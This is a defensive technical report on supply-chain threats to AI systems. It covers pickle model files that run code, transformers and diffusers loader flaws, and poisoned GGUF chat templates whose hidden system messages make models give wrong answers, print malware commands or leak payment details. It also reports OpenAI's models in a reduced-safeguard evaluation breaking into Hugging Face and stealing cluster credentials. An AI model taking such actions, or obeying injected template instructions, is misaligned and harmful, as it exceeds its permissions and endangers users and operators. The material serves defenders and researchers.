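# Supply-chain and model-registry threats to AI systems, and their detection in CI/CD pipelines before deployment

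## How models and software reach an AI system

The supply chain of an AI system consists of the parts its builders take from others and the services that deliver those parts. Few teams train a large language model or write an agent from scratch. Developers download a model that another organisation has trained, install software packages to run it, and add extensions for particular tasks. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker alters one of these parts or publishes a malicious one to reach the systems that use it. The attacker does not need to break into those systems, because their owners download and run the part themselves.

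An artifact is any file that such a team takes in or puts out, whether a package, a model file or a finished program. A registry, such as PyPI for Python packages or Hugging Face for models, stores artifacts and serves them by name. A dependency is a package that other software needs in order to run. Nobody chooses most dependencies directly; other packages require them. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, counted the dependencies of 48 open-source projects that together fill every role in an AI system, from collecting data to serving answers. The projects name 4,664 packages directly, and following the chain of dependencies to its end gave 11,508. For each line of code that a builder selects, dependencies bring in nearly four more.

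Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, traced what 3,859 applications use. In their data, 42.8% of models themselves rely on other models, typically because someone trained an existing model further. The researchers could easily list the software libraries from the files in which applications name them. For models, they had to depend largely on what publishers had written on their pages, and only 2,008 of the applications stated which models they used.

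### One pipeline, from code change to running agent

Suppose a company wants an agent that answers support tickets. Its team picks an open-weight model, whose weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior) anyone can download. The team adds an agent framework, a Python package that lets the model read a ticket, call tools and write a reply. It also takes a few agent skills from a public marketplace, including one for reading PDF attachments.

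The team keeps its own code on GitHub, a code-hosting service. Every change starts a CI/CD pipeline, the automated steps that build, test and release the software. These steps run on a machine called a runner, which on GitHub's own service is normally a new virtual machine for each job. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) describes how a job runs. GitHub sends the runner the job and the credentials the job needs. The runner then fetches the team's code, the dependencies and any ready-made steps other people have published, executes everything in order, and may publish the result to a registry. Strangers' code therefore runs on the same machine that holds the team's credentials. To keep the example simple, everything up to the approval runs in a single job.

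The pipeline first resolves dependencies, working out which version of every package to fetch. Python's usual installer, pip, takes the latest version that fits the team's constraints. If the team listed only the framework's name, pip will install the latest release even if it was published ten minutes ago. Pinning prevents this by fixing an artifact to one exact version. According to pip's documentation, a team that pins only the version number is still trusting PyPI and the certificates that identify it.

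A stricter way to pin a package is by its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that, in practice, no different file can be made to match. If the team records each package's hash in its own repository, pip rejects any download that does not match. PyPI also supplies a hash with each download, but according to pip's *Secure installs*, this is not a useful protection against tampering because the hash comes from the same remote source as the file. Once one package has a recorded hash, pip by default requires hashes for all the others, because a single unhashed dependency is enough to let malicious code in. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends pinning with hashes for all code used in model development in *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025). Hash pinning does not help if the release was already malicious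 when the team recorded its hash, since the pipeline will then install the same malicious file every time.

Installing a package can run code from it. On a runner, according to GitHub's *Compromised runners*, that code can reach the secrets in the job's environment variables, any other secret the workflow refers to, and the job's access token for the repository. The token works only for that repository and expires when the job ends, but an attacker's script can use it within a fraction of a second. If the team has not restricted the token's permissions, the script can change the repository's contents and published releases.

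Next, the pipeline downloads the model, which requires the team to trust Hugging Face and whoever controls the publisher's account. A model repository can change over time, like a code repository. NVIDIA's download helper, for example, fetches the latest state of the main branch unless the caller names a revision, so tomorrow's build may get different weights from today's. The team can again prevent this by pinning the version. Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* explains how to request an exact commit by its full-length hash. The credentials involved in this step are the team's Hugging Face token, if it uses one, and everything already on the runner.

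The skills come in at about the same point. An agent skill is a folder containing a file of plain-language instructions, SKILL.md, and often some scripts. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen agent products have since adopted it, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The major community marketplaces require no security review before publication, so the team is trusting each skill's author more or less directly. It is also trusting the author's later changes, because the user's approval attaches to the skill's name and still applies when the contents change.

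The runner then builds a container image, a single file that packs the application together with the system software it needs. The build starts from a base image made by someone else, often a chip vendor, that already includes machine-learning frameworks and libraries for computing on graphics processors. Cesarano and Monperrus call such images opaque because several upstream images and package collections end up inside one file, and no single list declares them all. The runner needs a password to store the finished image in the company's container registry. If a package ran malicious code during installation, it may still have a process running on the machine when that password arrives.

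Next, the team scans and tests the system. A scanner is a program that examines an artifact for known weaknesses or signs of malice, usually without running it. The functional tests, by contrast, load the model, start the agent and let it call the skills' scripts, perhaps with working keys to a test copy of the ticket system. At this point the team is trusting its test data and its scanners, which come from a registry like the rest of the software.

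A person then approves the release. According to GitHub's guidance, a team can require a reviewer's approval before a job can access its production credentials. Malware from the installation step therefore can't reach those credentials unless the reviewer approves the release. By then, however, the malware has had several minutes to copy the build credentials. The reviewer mostly has a scanner report and a list of passed tests to judge the release by.

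Deployment uses the most powerful credentials, those for the production cluster. Once deployed, the agent holds customers' messages and the keys to any tools it may call. The cluster may check the image's signature before starting it, but Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a compromised pipeline puts valid signatures on malicious output, because the legitimate build system produced it. Their example, from early 2026, is LiteLLM, a package for calling many different models.

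### Three kinds of harm

Along this route, the team can bring in code that runs when it is installed or loaded, instructions that steer the model or agent, or weights that contain a backdoor. A check for one of these generally misses the others.

Code, the familiar case, may sit in a package's installation script, in Python files that accompany a model, or in the model file itself. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes code-based model formats, which contain instructions for rebuilding objects in memory, from data-based formats such as Safetensors and GGUF, which can hold only values in a fixed layout. The main code-based format is pickle, Python's built-in way of storing objects. Of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, 9.3% still contained pickle-based models. Defenders can treat code like any other suspect program by reading it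 for dangerous operations or running it in isolation, or they can require a model format that cannot contain code.

A skill can be malicious without containing any code. A skill for reading PDFs could include one ordinary English sentence telling the agent to copy each customer's details into an outgoing request, and a malware scanner that looks for dangerous function calls would find nothing there. Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that a skill's directions and the material it works on reach the model as one stream of text. A database, by contrast, can keep a query separate from the values users supply, so a value never becomes a command. Checking a skill therefore requires judging what its text would lead an agent to do and whether that fits the skill's stated purpose. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this reliably, because a skill's short description is too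 loose to test the instructions against. The skill's scripts still need a code check. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) argues for a separate audit of skills before they run, partly because a single package can contain both instructions and code.

A backdoor is behaviour trained or edited into a model that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a certain phrase in a ticket. The model file contains neither malicious code nor readable instructions. Converting a model from pickle to Safetensors prevents code from running when the file is loaded, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so any backdoor remains. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC NZ) issued jointly with agencies in Australia, Britain, the United States and elsewhere, lists malicious code in model files, modified models and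 vulnerable software dependencies as separate risks. Safe file formats address the first of these. For modified models, the guidance mainly recommends using trusted sources and testing how the model behaves, but a test reveals a backdoor only if it happens to include the trigger.

### Why a model is harder to check than a package

Trained models are harder to inspect than ordinary software. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish artifacts whose behaviour follows from logic that someone wrote, such as scripts and container images, from trained artifacts, whose behaviour comes from data and a partly random process. An expert with enough time can read a package and work out what it does, but cannot do the same by reading billions of weights. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that a model's knowledge is spread across all its weights, and that changing a few may have little visible effect until the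 changes pass some threshold and the model behaves very differently. Checking the hash of the main weights file also leaves the smaller files around it unchecked. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points to adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without altering its main file, and to tokenizers, which cut text into the units that the model processes.

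A model's weights are also hard to verify because nobody has a correct copy to compare them with. For ordinary software, an independent party can sometimes compile the same source code in the same environment and check whether the result matches the published file bit for bit. A mismatch points to tampering. Training can't be repeated this exactly, because the order in which graphics processors finish their work and the rounding of numbers vary from run to run. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that these differences compound over millions of steps until two runs without tampering give different weights. A hash shows that the team received the file the publisher posted, but not how that file was made.

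The joint guidance from NCSC NZ and its partners lists reproducible builds among the protections for models. This probably makes sense for the steps that repeat exactly, such as converting a finished model from one format to another. Cesarano and Monperrus similarly propose confining the unverifiable part of the process to the training step. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) concludes that publishing a model's weights and training data does not meaningfully help detect a poisoned model. It also concludes that an outsider who audits the published training procedure has no guarantee that the developer followed it.

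A team could compare the model's behaviour instead of its files, but that also requires a standard. No document specifies how a language model should answer every possible ticket. An earlier version of the model is a poor standard because the publisher retrained it to change its answers. Even if a team has a set of expected answers, the comparison is worthless if someone has tampered with those too, according to the joint guidance.

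### The attacker

The rest of this report assumes an attacker who can publish to a registry or take over a publisher's account, but who starts with no access to the victim's machines. Li and colleagues assume much the same attacker for skills. That attacker can publish under any identity, change an artifact after people have begun to use it, register package names on public registries, control whatever a skill downloads while it runs, and inflate download counts on marketplaces that rank by them. The attacker cannot break cryptography or force anyone to install anything.

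If this attacker has only their own account, they have to attract users, usually with a lookalike, a malicious package or model whose name or page imitates a genuine one. An attacker who has taken over a real publisher's account can instead publish an injected release, a malicious version of a genuine package under its real name, which reaches every pipeline that automatically takes the latest version. Li and colleagues leave manipulated weights outside their scope, but this report includes them because uploading an altered model takes no more access than uploading an altered package. This description of the attacker does not cover a dishonest employee of the support company or an intruder already inside its network.

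An attacker who starts with no access may gain it later. If the support company also publishes its own package, the runner that builds its agent may hold the credentials for releasing that package. The registry would treat an attacker who copies those credentials as a trusted publisher.

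## Code that runs when a model is loaded

In the support company's pipeline, the functional tests load the model. One line of Python names a model, and a library downloads its files, reads them and builds the model in memory. If an attacker wrote one of those files and it can make the library call a function they chose, the attacker can run code on the runner before the model answers any test tickets. Whether this is possible depends on the weight format, the other files in the repository and the library version.

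### Pickle files as small programs

A Python object can contain other objects of any class, so no fixed layout suits them all. Pickle instead stores instructions for rebuilding the object, and deserialization carries them out to recreate the object in memory. The loader is a small stack machine. It reads the file from start to finish, treats certain bytes as commands (opcodes), and keeps intermediate results on a stack, where it adds and removes items at the top. Most opcodes put a number or text on the stack or gather items into a list, but a few import a function by name, and others call it.

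A harmless file that prints the word "hello" needs six instructions. In the oldest version of the format it is 27 bytes long.

| Opcode | What the loader does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL, followed by the names `builtins` and `print` | Imports Python's built-in module and fetches its `print` function | `print` |
| MARK | Adds a marker | `print`, marker |
| UNICODE, followed by `hello` | Adds the text | `print`, marker, "hello" |
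| TUPLE | Gathers everything above the marker into one group of arguments | `print`, ("hello") |
| REDUCE | Removes the function and its arguments, calls the function and adds the result | None |
| STOP | Ends, and returns the top item to the program that opened the file | empty |

Loading the file prints "hello" on the screen, although the program that opened it never called `print` itself. The program gets back None, Python's value for "nothing", because that is what `print` returns. If an attacker replaced `print` with a function that runs system commands, loading the file would run a command with all the permissions of the person or job that loaded it. An attacker can also add such a call to a real model file and leave the model on the stack at the end, so that loading succeeds and the model works normally.

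Harmless files also contain imports and calls, so a defender can't reject every file that contains a call. A Python class can specify a function and arguments for rebuilding its objects, and an ordinary PyTorch file calls PyTorch's own functions to reassemble each tensor (an array of numbers, such as one layer's weights). Qin and colleagues divide an attack into an import, which only prepares the machine, and a dangerous later step that calls or alters what the file imported. To judge a file, a defender has to know which functions it imports and what it does with them.

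### What PyTorch permits

PyTorch, a widely used framework for building and training models, made pickle its official format in 2018. According to *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025), this effectively made pickle the industry standard, even though its dangers were already well documented. Pickle was convenient because it is compact and can save complicated objects whole, so a researcher could store a half-finished training run with one line of code and resume it later. Accepting the risk for this convenience is reasonable when people load their own files, but much less so when they load files downloaded from strangers.

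PyTorch addresses this risk with a restricted loader, which the `weights_only` option turns on. It supports fewer opcodes than Python's loader and checks every function or class that a file references against an allowlist. The allowlist covers what weights need: tensors, numbers, text, lists, dictionaries and the PyTorch functions that rebuild tensors. The loader rejects everything else, so the "hello" file would fail at its first instruction. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has used the restricted loader unless the caller turns it off.

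The new default stopped some legitimate files from loading. If a developer saved a whole model object, the file refers to the developer's own class, which is not on the allowlist. The user can add that class to the allowlist or set `weights_only=False`, which restores the old behaviour. PyTorch's error message mentions both options and warns that the second can run arbitrary code, but someone trying to fix a failing build may well choose it anyway because it always works.

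The restricted loader should be enough to stop the cruder attacks seen in practice. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes PyTorch files that one suspicious account uploaded to Hugging Face. When `torch.load`, PyTorch's loading function, read them in the old, unrestricted way, they ran a shell command that downloaded and started a remote access trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of the machine. Two of the files were 495 bytes long, far too small to contain a useful model, and Hugging Face was already showing a warning about them. The restricted loader would have stopped with an error, because PyTorch's allowlist doesn't include functions that run shell commands.

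In April 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in PyTorch's restricted loader, listed in the public CVE catalogue as CVE-2025-32434. In PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a crafted file could run code even with `weights_only=True`. Teams that had turned on this option before it became the default were therefore still exposed until they upgraded to 2.6.

### Archives, compressed files and Keras layers

PyTorch's restriction applies only to files loaded through its own function with the default settings. Liu and colleagues found 22 distinct paths by which data reaches a pickle loader in PyTorch, NumPy, Joblib, TensorFlow/Keras and NVIDIA's NeMo. In most of them, the pickle is inside another file format, because frameworks bundle weights with configuration files into an archive and compress large files to save space. A NeMo checkpoint, for example, is a TAR archive containing a pickle-based PyTorch checkpoint.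 Joblib, a Python library often used to save small models, supports several kinds of compression. A file's extension therefore doesn't reliably show whether loading it will run pickle instructions. Qin and colleagues had to look at 13 extensions and then confirm what the files were by loading PyTorch files in an isolated container and opening NeMo archives to look for the checkpoint.

Keras, a library for building neural networks, could also run code from a model file through Lambda layers, which let a developer use any Python function as a layer. When someone saved such a model in the older HDF5 format, the file included the function's compiled code, and Keras could execute it when rebuilding the model. Keras's newer file format has a safe mode that blocks these layers by default.

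*Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) contrasts pickle with SavedModel, TensorFlow's default format, which stores the model as a graph of TensorFlow operations and cannot directly execute arbitrary Python. SavedModel is safer in that respect, but its graph can include operations that read and write files, and TensorFlow's developers tell users to treat a model as a program.

### Safetensors

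Hugging Face's Safetensors format contains no executable instructions. The first eight bytes of a file give the length of the header, which is structured text listing each tensor's name, number type, shape, and the positions where its data begins and ends. The header can also include free text about the model. Everything after it is raw numbers.

Before returning any data, the safetensors loader checks that the header is within a fixed size limit and that its text parses properly. It also checks that each tensor's stated shape and number type match the exact number of bytes assigned to it, and that the tensors fill the rest of the file without gaps or overlaps. Ruling out gaps and overlaps makes it harder to hide a second file among the weights. Unlike a pickle file, a safetensors file can't name a function for the loader to call, because its header has no field for one. Loading it can therefore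 only produce named arrays of numbers, unless the loader has a bug.

Speed helped the safetensors format spread. According to PyTorch, a program can map tensors directly from disk into memory without copying them, and can load a single tensor without reading the whole file. Hugging Face contributed safetensors to the Linux Foundation in March 2026. The foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* describes it as one of the most widely adopted formats for storing tensors in open-source machine learning.

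Safetensors protects only the act of reading the weights. It doesn't remove a backdoor from them or show who wrote them. Conversion from pickle can also be a weak point, because the converter has to load the pickle before it can write the safe copy, and loading it can run malicious code. TechRadar's *AI models could be attacked, flawed by this Hugging Face security issue* reported that researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found that an attacker could abuse Hugging Face's service for converting PyTorch models to safetensors and use it to hijack other people's models.

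A pickled model can include a description of how to assemble it, but a safetensors file contains only numbers, so using them requires separate code. The loading library already has that code for common architectures. For unusual ones, the publisher often puts Python files in the repository.

### How much pickle remains

Pickle no longer seems to dominate storage among newer models, although Liu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it still dominated model storage in practice. The best recent figure is the 9.3% that Qin and colleagues found among popular new repositories. Their sample contained 10,125 files that looked as if they might use pickle, and Hugging Face's scanner returned a valid pickle result for 8,859 of them. It labelled 5,840 of these "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The "caution" label, given to a third of these files, mostly leaves the decision to the user. Liu and colleagues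 explain that the scanner keeps lists of permitted and forbidden functions, and asks users to examine the file themselves when a function is on neither list. Most users lack the expertise to do so.

The 9.3% applies only to the sample of 10,023 repositories. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026, so the sample covers about 0.3% of them. The sample deliberately excludes old and obscure repositories. Pickle was the norm when the old ones were created, so the share across the whole registry is probably higher.

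It is also a share of repositories, not of downloads. The sample excludes old pickle checkpoints, even those that thousands of pipelines fetch every day. It also counts a new repository that offers both formats as containing pickle, even if almost everyone loads the safetensors copy. It remains unclear how much of today's download traffic is pickle. A team's own list of models is a better guide to whether it should ban the format than either figure.

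### Python files in the repository

When a model repository includes its own Python files, a setting in its `config.json` tells Hugging Face's libraries which of them define the model. The libraries refuse to run these files unless the user passes `trust_remote_code=True`, and they display a message that names the file and suggests reading it first. PyTorch's model hub has a similar option called `trust_repo`. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examined the practice of running code from model repositories across several hosting platforms, including the Chinese service ModelScope.

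When the option is on, the publisher's code runs with the user's permissions, whatever the format of the weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that in the ARTEX campaign of November 2026, the malicious Python ran before the library read any weights.

The `trust_remote_code` option suits interactive use better than a pipeline. A researcher can read the model's code and allow it to run once, but a pipeline script that sets `trust_remote_code=True` gives permission for every later build, including builds that fetch code nobody has read. Pinning the repository to a reviewed commit limits the permission to the code that the team has read.

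Leaving the option off ought to be enough to keep a publisher's Python from running. In 2026 researchers showed repeatedly that it was not.

### The transformers flaws

Most developers load language models with Transformers, a Hugging Face library. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that a flaw in the library, CVE-2026-4372, affected even organisations following Hugging Face's security guidance. Pluto Security's researchers found the flaw, and their *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* explains how three ordinary design choices combined to create it.

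When transformers read a model's `config.json`, it copied every field onto an object in memory, including fields that only the library's own code should set. One of these internal fields selected the code for attention, the operation that relates parts of a text to one another. The library could also fetch faster versions of that code, called kernels, from Hugging Face. If the field contained text formatted like a repository name, transformers downloaded that repository and imported its Python code without checking `trust_remote_code`. A publisher could therefore supply harmless safetensors weights and put the attack in a single line of configuration.

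GitLab and Pluto Security agree that version 5.3.0 fixed the vulnerability, but they disagree on which earlier versions it affected. GitLab's advisory, *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), lists every version before 5.3.0. Pluto Security lists only 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only when the optional `kernels` package is also installed. Pluto's range is probably correct, because its researchers identified the August 2025 change that introduced the vulnerable code path. A dependency checker that relies on GitLab's advisory will also flag versions before 4.56.0.

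Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in the six months before the fix, but that number overstates the exposure. Over the same period, people downloaded the `kernels` package about 1.7 million times, less than 1% as often. Pluto replies that those installations are concentrated on machines with graphics processors, which tend to hold the most valuable credentials. That seems fair, but it concerns how bad each case could be and doesn't increase the number of machines at risk.

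Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026, ten days after the report, and mentioned it in one line of the release notes alongside routine changes. The CVE entry did not appear until 24 May, so for 81 days a scanner that compares installed packages with published CVEs could not flag the vulnerable versions. Nearly three months after the fix, those versions still made up about 23% of weekly installs. The published severity score was 7.8 out of 10, which counts as "high", so a pipeline that blocks only "critical" findings would have let the package through even after the entry appeared.

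Hugging Face's fix stops a configuration file from setting two named internal fields and requires `trust_remote_code=True` for kernels from outside an official Hugging Face organisation. Pluto Security objects that the first part is a denylist, which blocks only the fields somebody thought of, and would have preferred an allowlist of permitted fields. A second flaw from the same period lends some support to this view. *CVE-2026-5241*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), concerns LightGlue, a model for matching points between images. LightGlue's configuration code read a value for `trust_remote_code` from the downloaded `config.json` and used it when loading a nested part of the model. An untrusted repository could therefore enable its own code even when the user had explicitly refused it. NVD's description names version 5.2.0, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* lists all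 versions before 5.5.0 as affected, so a team that upgraded to 5.3.0 for the kernel flaw needed to upgrade again.

In September 2026, CERT/CC, a vulnerability-coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, reported a milder problem in Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 (*Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk*). When a model came with a custom Python script to control text generation, the library saved the script to a local cache before asking for permission to run it. The library did not run the script without consent, but the file stayed in the cache after a refusal, and CERT/CC warns that a later, trusted load might use it. This matters more for pipelines that keep a cache between builds than for runners that start clean. CERT/CC knew of no patch on 1 September and advised clearing the cache.

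### The diffusers flaws

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. In July 2026, *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) described several ways to bypass Diffusers' version of the same safeguard. Three CVEs cover these bypasses, which have a common cause. Diffusers first downloaded the repository and checked it for custom code. Separate code then reread the configuration from disk and decided which Python file to import. An attacker only had to make the second step find a file that the check had missed.

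In CVE-2026-44827, when the user asked for no custom code, the loader converted Python's `None` value into text and looked for a file called `None.py`, while the check did not. A repository with a file of that name could run code and still return a working model, with no change to its configuration. MITRE's *CVE-2026-44827*, the official record, confirms that the victim only had to load the repository.

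CVE-2026-45804 was a race condition in Diffusers, which fetched the configuration in one request and the remaining files in another, taking the newest version each time. A publisher who changed the repository between the two requests could get unchecked code past the safeguard. Zaban and Shani measured the gap at about 0.3 seconds, which is too short to target a particular victim, but a publisher who repeatedly made and reversed the change on a popular repository would eventually succeed against someone. The attack worked only if the files weren't already in the local cache. A CI runner that starts with an empty cache downloads them again on every build, which gives the attacker many more chances than a developer's laptop would.

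GitLab's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) covers three further variants. In one, the user took a model from one repository and custom code from another, and diffusers checked the wrong repository's list of files. In the other two, the model was already in a local folder, so diffusers had nothing to download and skipped the check, which was part of the download function. This affects pipelines that download a model, scan the folder and then load it from disk, as security guidance usually recommends.

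Version 0.38.0, which Hugging Face released at the end of April, fixes all three CVEs. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that this version moves the check to the step that loads the code. NVD's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) also lists 0.38.0 as the fixed version for the timing flaw.

| Flaw | Library | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
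| CVE-2026-4372, kernel named in the configuration | transformers | Before 5.3.0 in the advisory; 4.56.0 to 5.2.x with `kernels` in the finders' account | 5.3.0 |
| CVE-2026-5241, LightGlue configuration | transformers | Before 5.5.0 | 5.5.0 |
| CVE-2026-80047, code saved before consent | transformers | 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 | No patch by 1 September 2026 |
| CVE-2026-44513, CVE-2026-44827 and CVE-2026-45804 | diffusers | Before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 |

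Pinning a model to an exact commit would have prevented the timing attack, because both requests would have fetched the same files. It would not have helped against `None.py` if the file was already in the pinned commit. Zaban and Shani also reported a related weakness in transformers, which Hugging Face has acknowledged. After a user agrees to run a repository's code, some loading paths fetch the latest version of that code instead of the version the configuration came from. The library prints a warning but still runs the code. Pinning also prevents this mismatch.

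Pluto Security concludes that teams should assume any function that loads a model may run untrusted code, regardless of its safety options. That means loading models in an isolated process with no production credentials and restricted internet access. An intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why the credentials matter. Zaban and Shani write that a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's data-processing machines, and the intruder collected cloud and cluster credentials from there and moved into several internal clusters. OpenAI later said that the intruder was its own models, running in an evaluation with deliberately reduced safeguards. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public models or packages.

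## Hidden instructions and programs inside model files

A team that refuses pickle files and custom Python can still use formats that hold only data. The usual one for models that people run on their own machines is GGUF, which packs the weights and the settings needed to use them into a single file. An attacker can still use a GGUF file to hide text that steers the model or a program that something else later unpacks and starts. In November 2026 a researcher found both on Hugging Face.

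Model developers usually release full-size weights and leave the GGUF versions to volunteers, who quantize the weights (store each number with fewer bits) so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories as of April 2026. People who download a GGUF file often have to trust the volunteer as well as the developer.

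### The layout of a GGUF file

A GGUF file has five parts, in this order:

1. The header identifies the format and its version, and gives the number of tensors and metadata entries.
2. The metadata is a list of named values, including the model's architecture, its tokenizer settings and its chat template.
3. The tensor table gives each tensor's name, shape, number type and position within the weights.
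4. Padding fills the space up to the next multiple of a set number of bytes, 32 by default.
5. The weights follow.

A runtime is the program that loads a model and generates its answers. It uses the table to find each tensor and reads only the tensors' bytes. According to Düzgün, runtimes such as llama.cpp and LM Studio ignore everything after the last tensor and give no warning. An attacker can therefore append a whole Windows program, and the model will load and answer as before. The safetensors loader, by contrast, rejects a file with leftover bytes.

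A defender can find such an addition by comparing the file's actual length with its expected length. The expected length is the start of the weights plus the end of the farthest tensor, apart from a little padding. If the file is eleven megabytes longer than that, it contains something the model doesn't use.

### How a chat template can add instructions

A language model reads a conversation as one continuous text. The chat template, a small program written in the templating language Jinja2, assembles that text and marks where each speaker begins. It can contain conditions and loops, which publishers use for ordinary purposes such as describing the tools an agent may call. Elliott (2026) points out in *The Program You Never Read* that the runtime executes the template on every prompt, yet users almost never look at it.

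A template can also check the user's message for a phrase and, if the phrase is there, add a system message, which developers train models to treat as instructions from whoever runs them. The added message doesn't appear in the chat window. At the support company, a poisoned template could check for the word "invoice" and add an instruction to send the customer to a different payment page. A filter that examines customers' messages would miss the instruction because it isn't in them.

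A chat template can add hidden instructions to a model's prompt without running the attacker's code on the machine. Templates have also been able to run code. JFrog describes one publicly known case, CVE-2024-34359, in which a GGUF template could execute Python through versions of the llama-cpp-python library before 0.2.72. Runtimes written in C++ prevent this by using a restricted Jinja2 engine with no Python behind it, but they can't stop a template from adding text, because that is what templates are for. Switching to Safetensors doesn't remove the problem, since those models also come with chat templates, in a separate file.

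### How reliably models obey a poisoned template

Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described poisoned GGUF templates in July 2025. Fogel and colleagues then tested the attack on 18 models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each of four conditions: the original or poisoned template, with or without a trigger phrase that politely asked for precision. When the phrase appeared, the poisoned template added an instruction to give plausible wrong answers.

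Accuracy averaged 90% with the original template and no trigger, but 15% with the poisoned template and the trigger. With only the poisoned template or only the trigger, it stayed within about two percentage points of normal on average. This is expected, since both templates produce the same text without the trigger phrase, so a functional test can't distinguish them. The effect varied a lot between models. Llama-3.1-70B got one question in 500 right, while Qwen3-4B still answered 68% correctly.

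In a second experiment, the template told the model to include an attacker's link in its answers. Models did so 90% of the time when the link was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when it was encoded. They never produced it in the other three conditions. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models which follow instructions better are easier to exploit. Within the Llama family, larger models included the visible link more often, from 39% of the time in the smallest to 100% in the largest, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't establish a cause.

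The researchers also repeated the tests on three models in four runtimes (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang). Accuracy with the trigger fell to between 2% and 10% in every combination. Changing the runtime doesn't prevent the attack, because all four execute the template before the model processes any input.

The same method can make an agent take actions as well as give wrong answers. Fogel and colleagues gave a web-browsing agent a poisoned model and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the test card's details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing in three trials that never reached the checkout.

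Larger tests on agent benchmarks gave more mixed results. On AgentDojo, the attack succeeded in 61% of runs with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B, compared with less than 1% without the trigger. Qwen3-8B rarely refused the hidden instruction; more often it overlooked the instruction while reasoning or ran out of space to reason. A second benchmark measured whether agents chose an attacker's tool. Mistral-8B did so in 83% of runs and GPT-OSS-20B in 34%, though GPT-OSS-20B also chose the tool in 15% of runs without the trigger.

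Fogel and colleagues conclude that the attack bypassed every prompt-injection defence they tried. One defence cut the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks, so their conclusion holds in practice.

They also uploaded poisoned models to Hugging Face, whose scanners raised no warning. Hugging Face had already replied to their report in June 2025 that the behaviour was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

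### The November 2026 scan

For a while there was little sign of anyone using the method against real users. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* surveyed about 156,000 GGUF models listed in January 2026 and found no exploitation. To save bandwidth, the survey read only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, which is enough for the metadata but would miss a program at the end. *Canary*, an audit of 185,000 models, found 24 dangerous templates. Twenty contained code aimed at vulnerable loaders, and four manipulated the model's output without running any code. At least some of these look like experiments, since the clearest of the four was in a repository with "test" in its name.

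On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for the Malspark project. Of these, 226,310 held GGUF files, with 2.56 petabytes of weights between them (Faisal, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, 2026). The scan parsed 572,184 chat templates without running them (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT*, 2026). It found five malicious models from two accounts, which had 2,428 downloads by the next day.

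| Account | Models | Downloads by 27 November | Hidden in the file | What the attack still needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | Two, uploaded on 22 and 24 November | 1,946 | A Windows program after the last tensor and, from 26 November, an instruction in the template | A user who runs a command the model prints |
| timdedid | Three identical copies of one small model, uploaded on 21 and 22 November | 482 | An instruction in the template | An agent that obeys and has permission to run commands |

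Both accounts advertised their models as "uncensored". Mir2k's hidden program was a remote access trojan that could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, watch the screen and webcam, and mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. In one model, about half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, the program was compressed, which removed the byte patterns that antivirus software recognises. The poisoned template added a system message telling the model to begin every answer with a command. Loading the model did not start the program, but if the user copied the command into PowerShell, the Windows command tool, it extracted the program from the model file and started it.

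When a prompt contained a phrase found in many ordinary questions, the timdedid template added a fake system instruction to download a script and run it secretly. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so nobody has reported what it would have done. It is also unclear how often the attack would work, since the model had only 1.7 billion weights and the scan didn't measure whether it followed the instruction.

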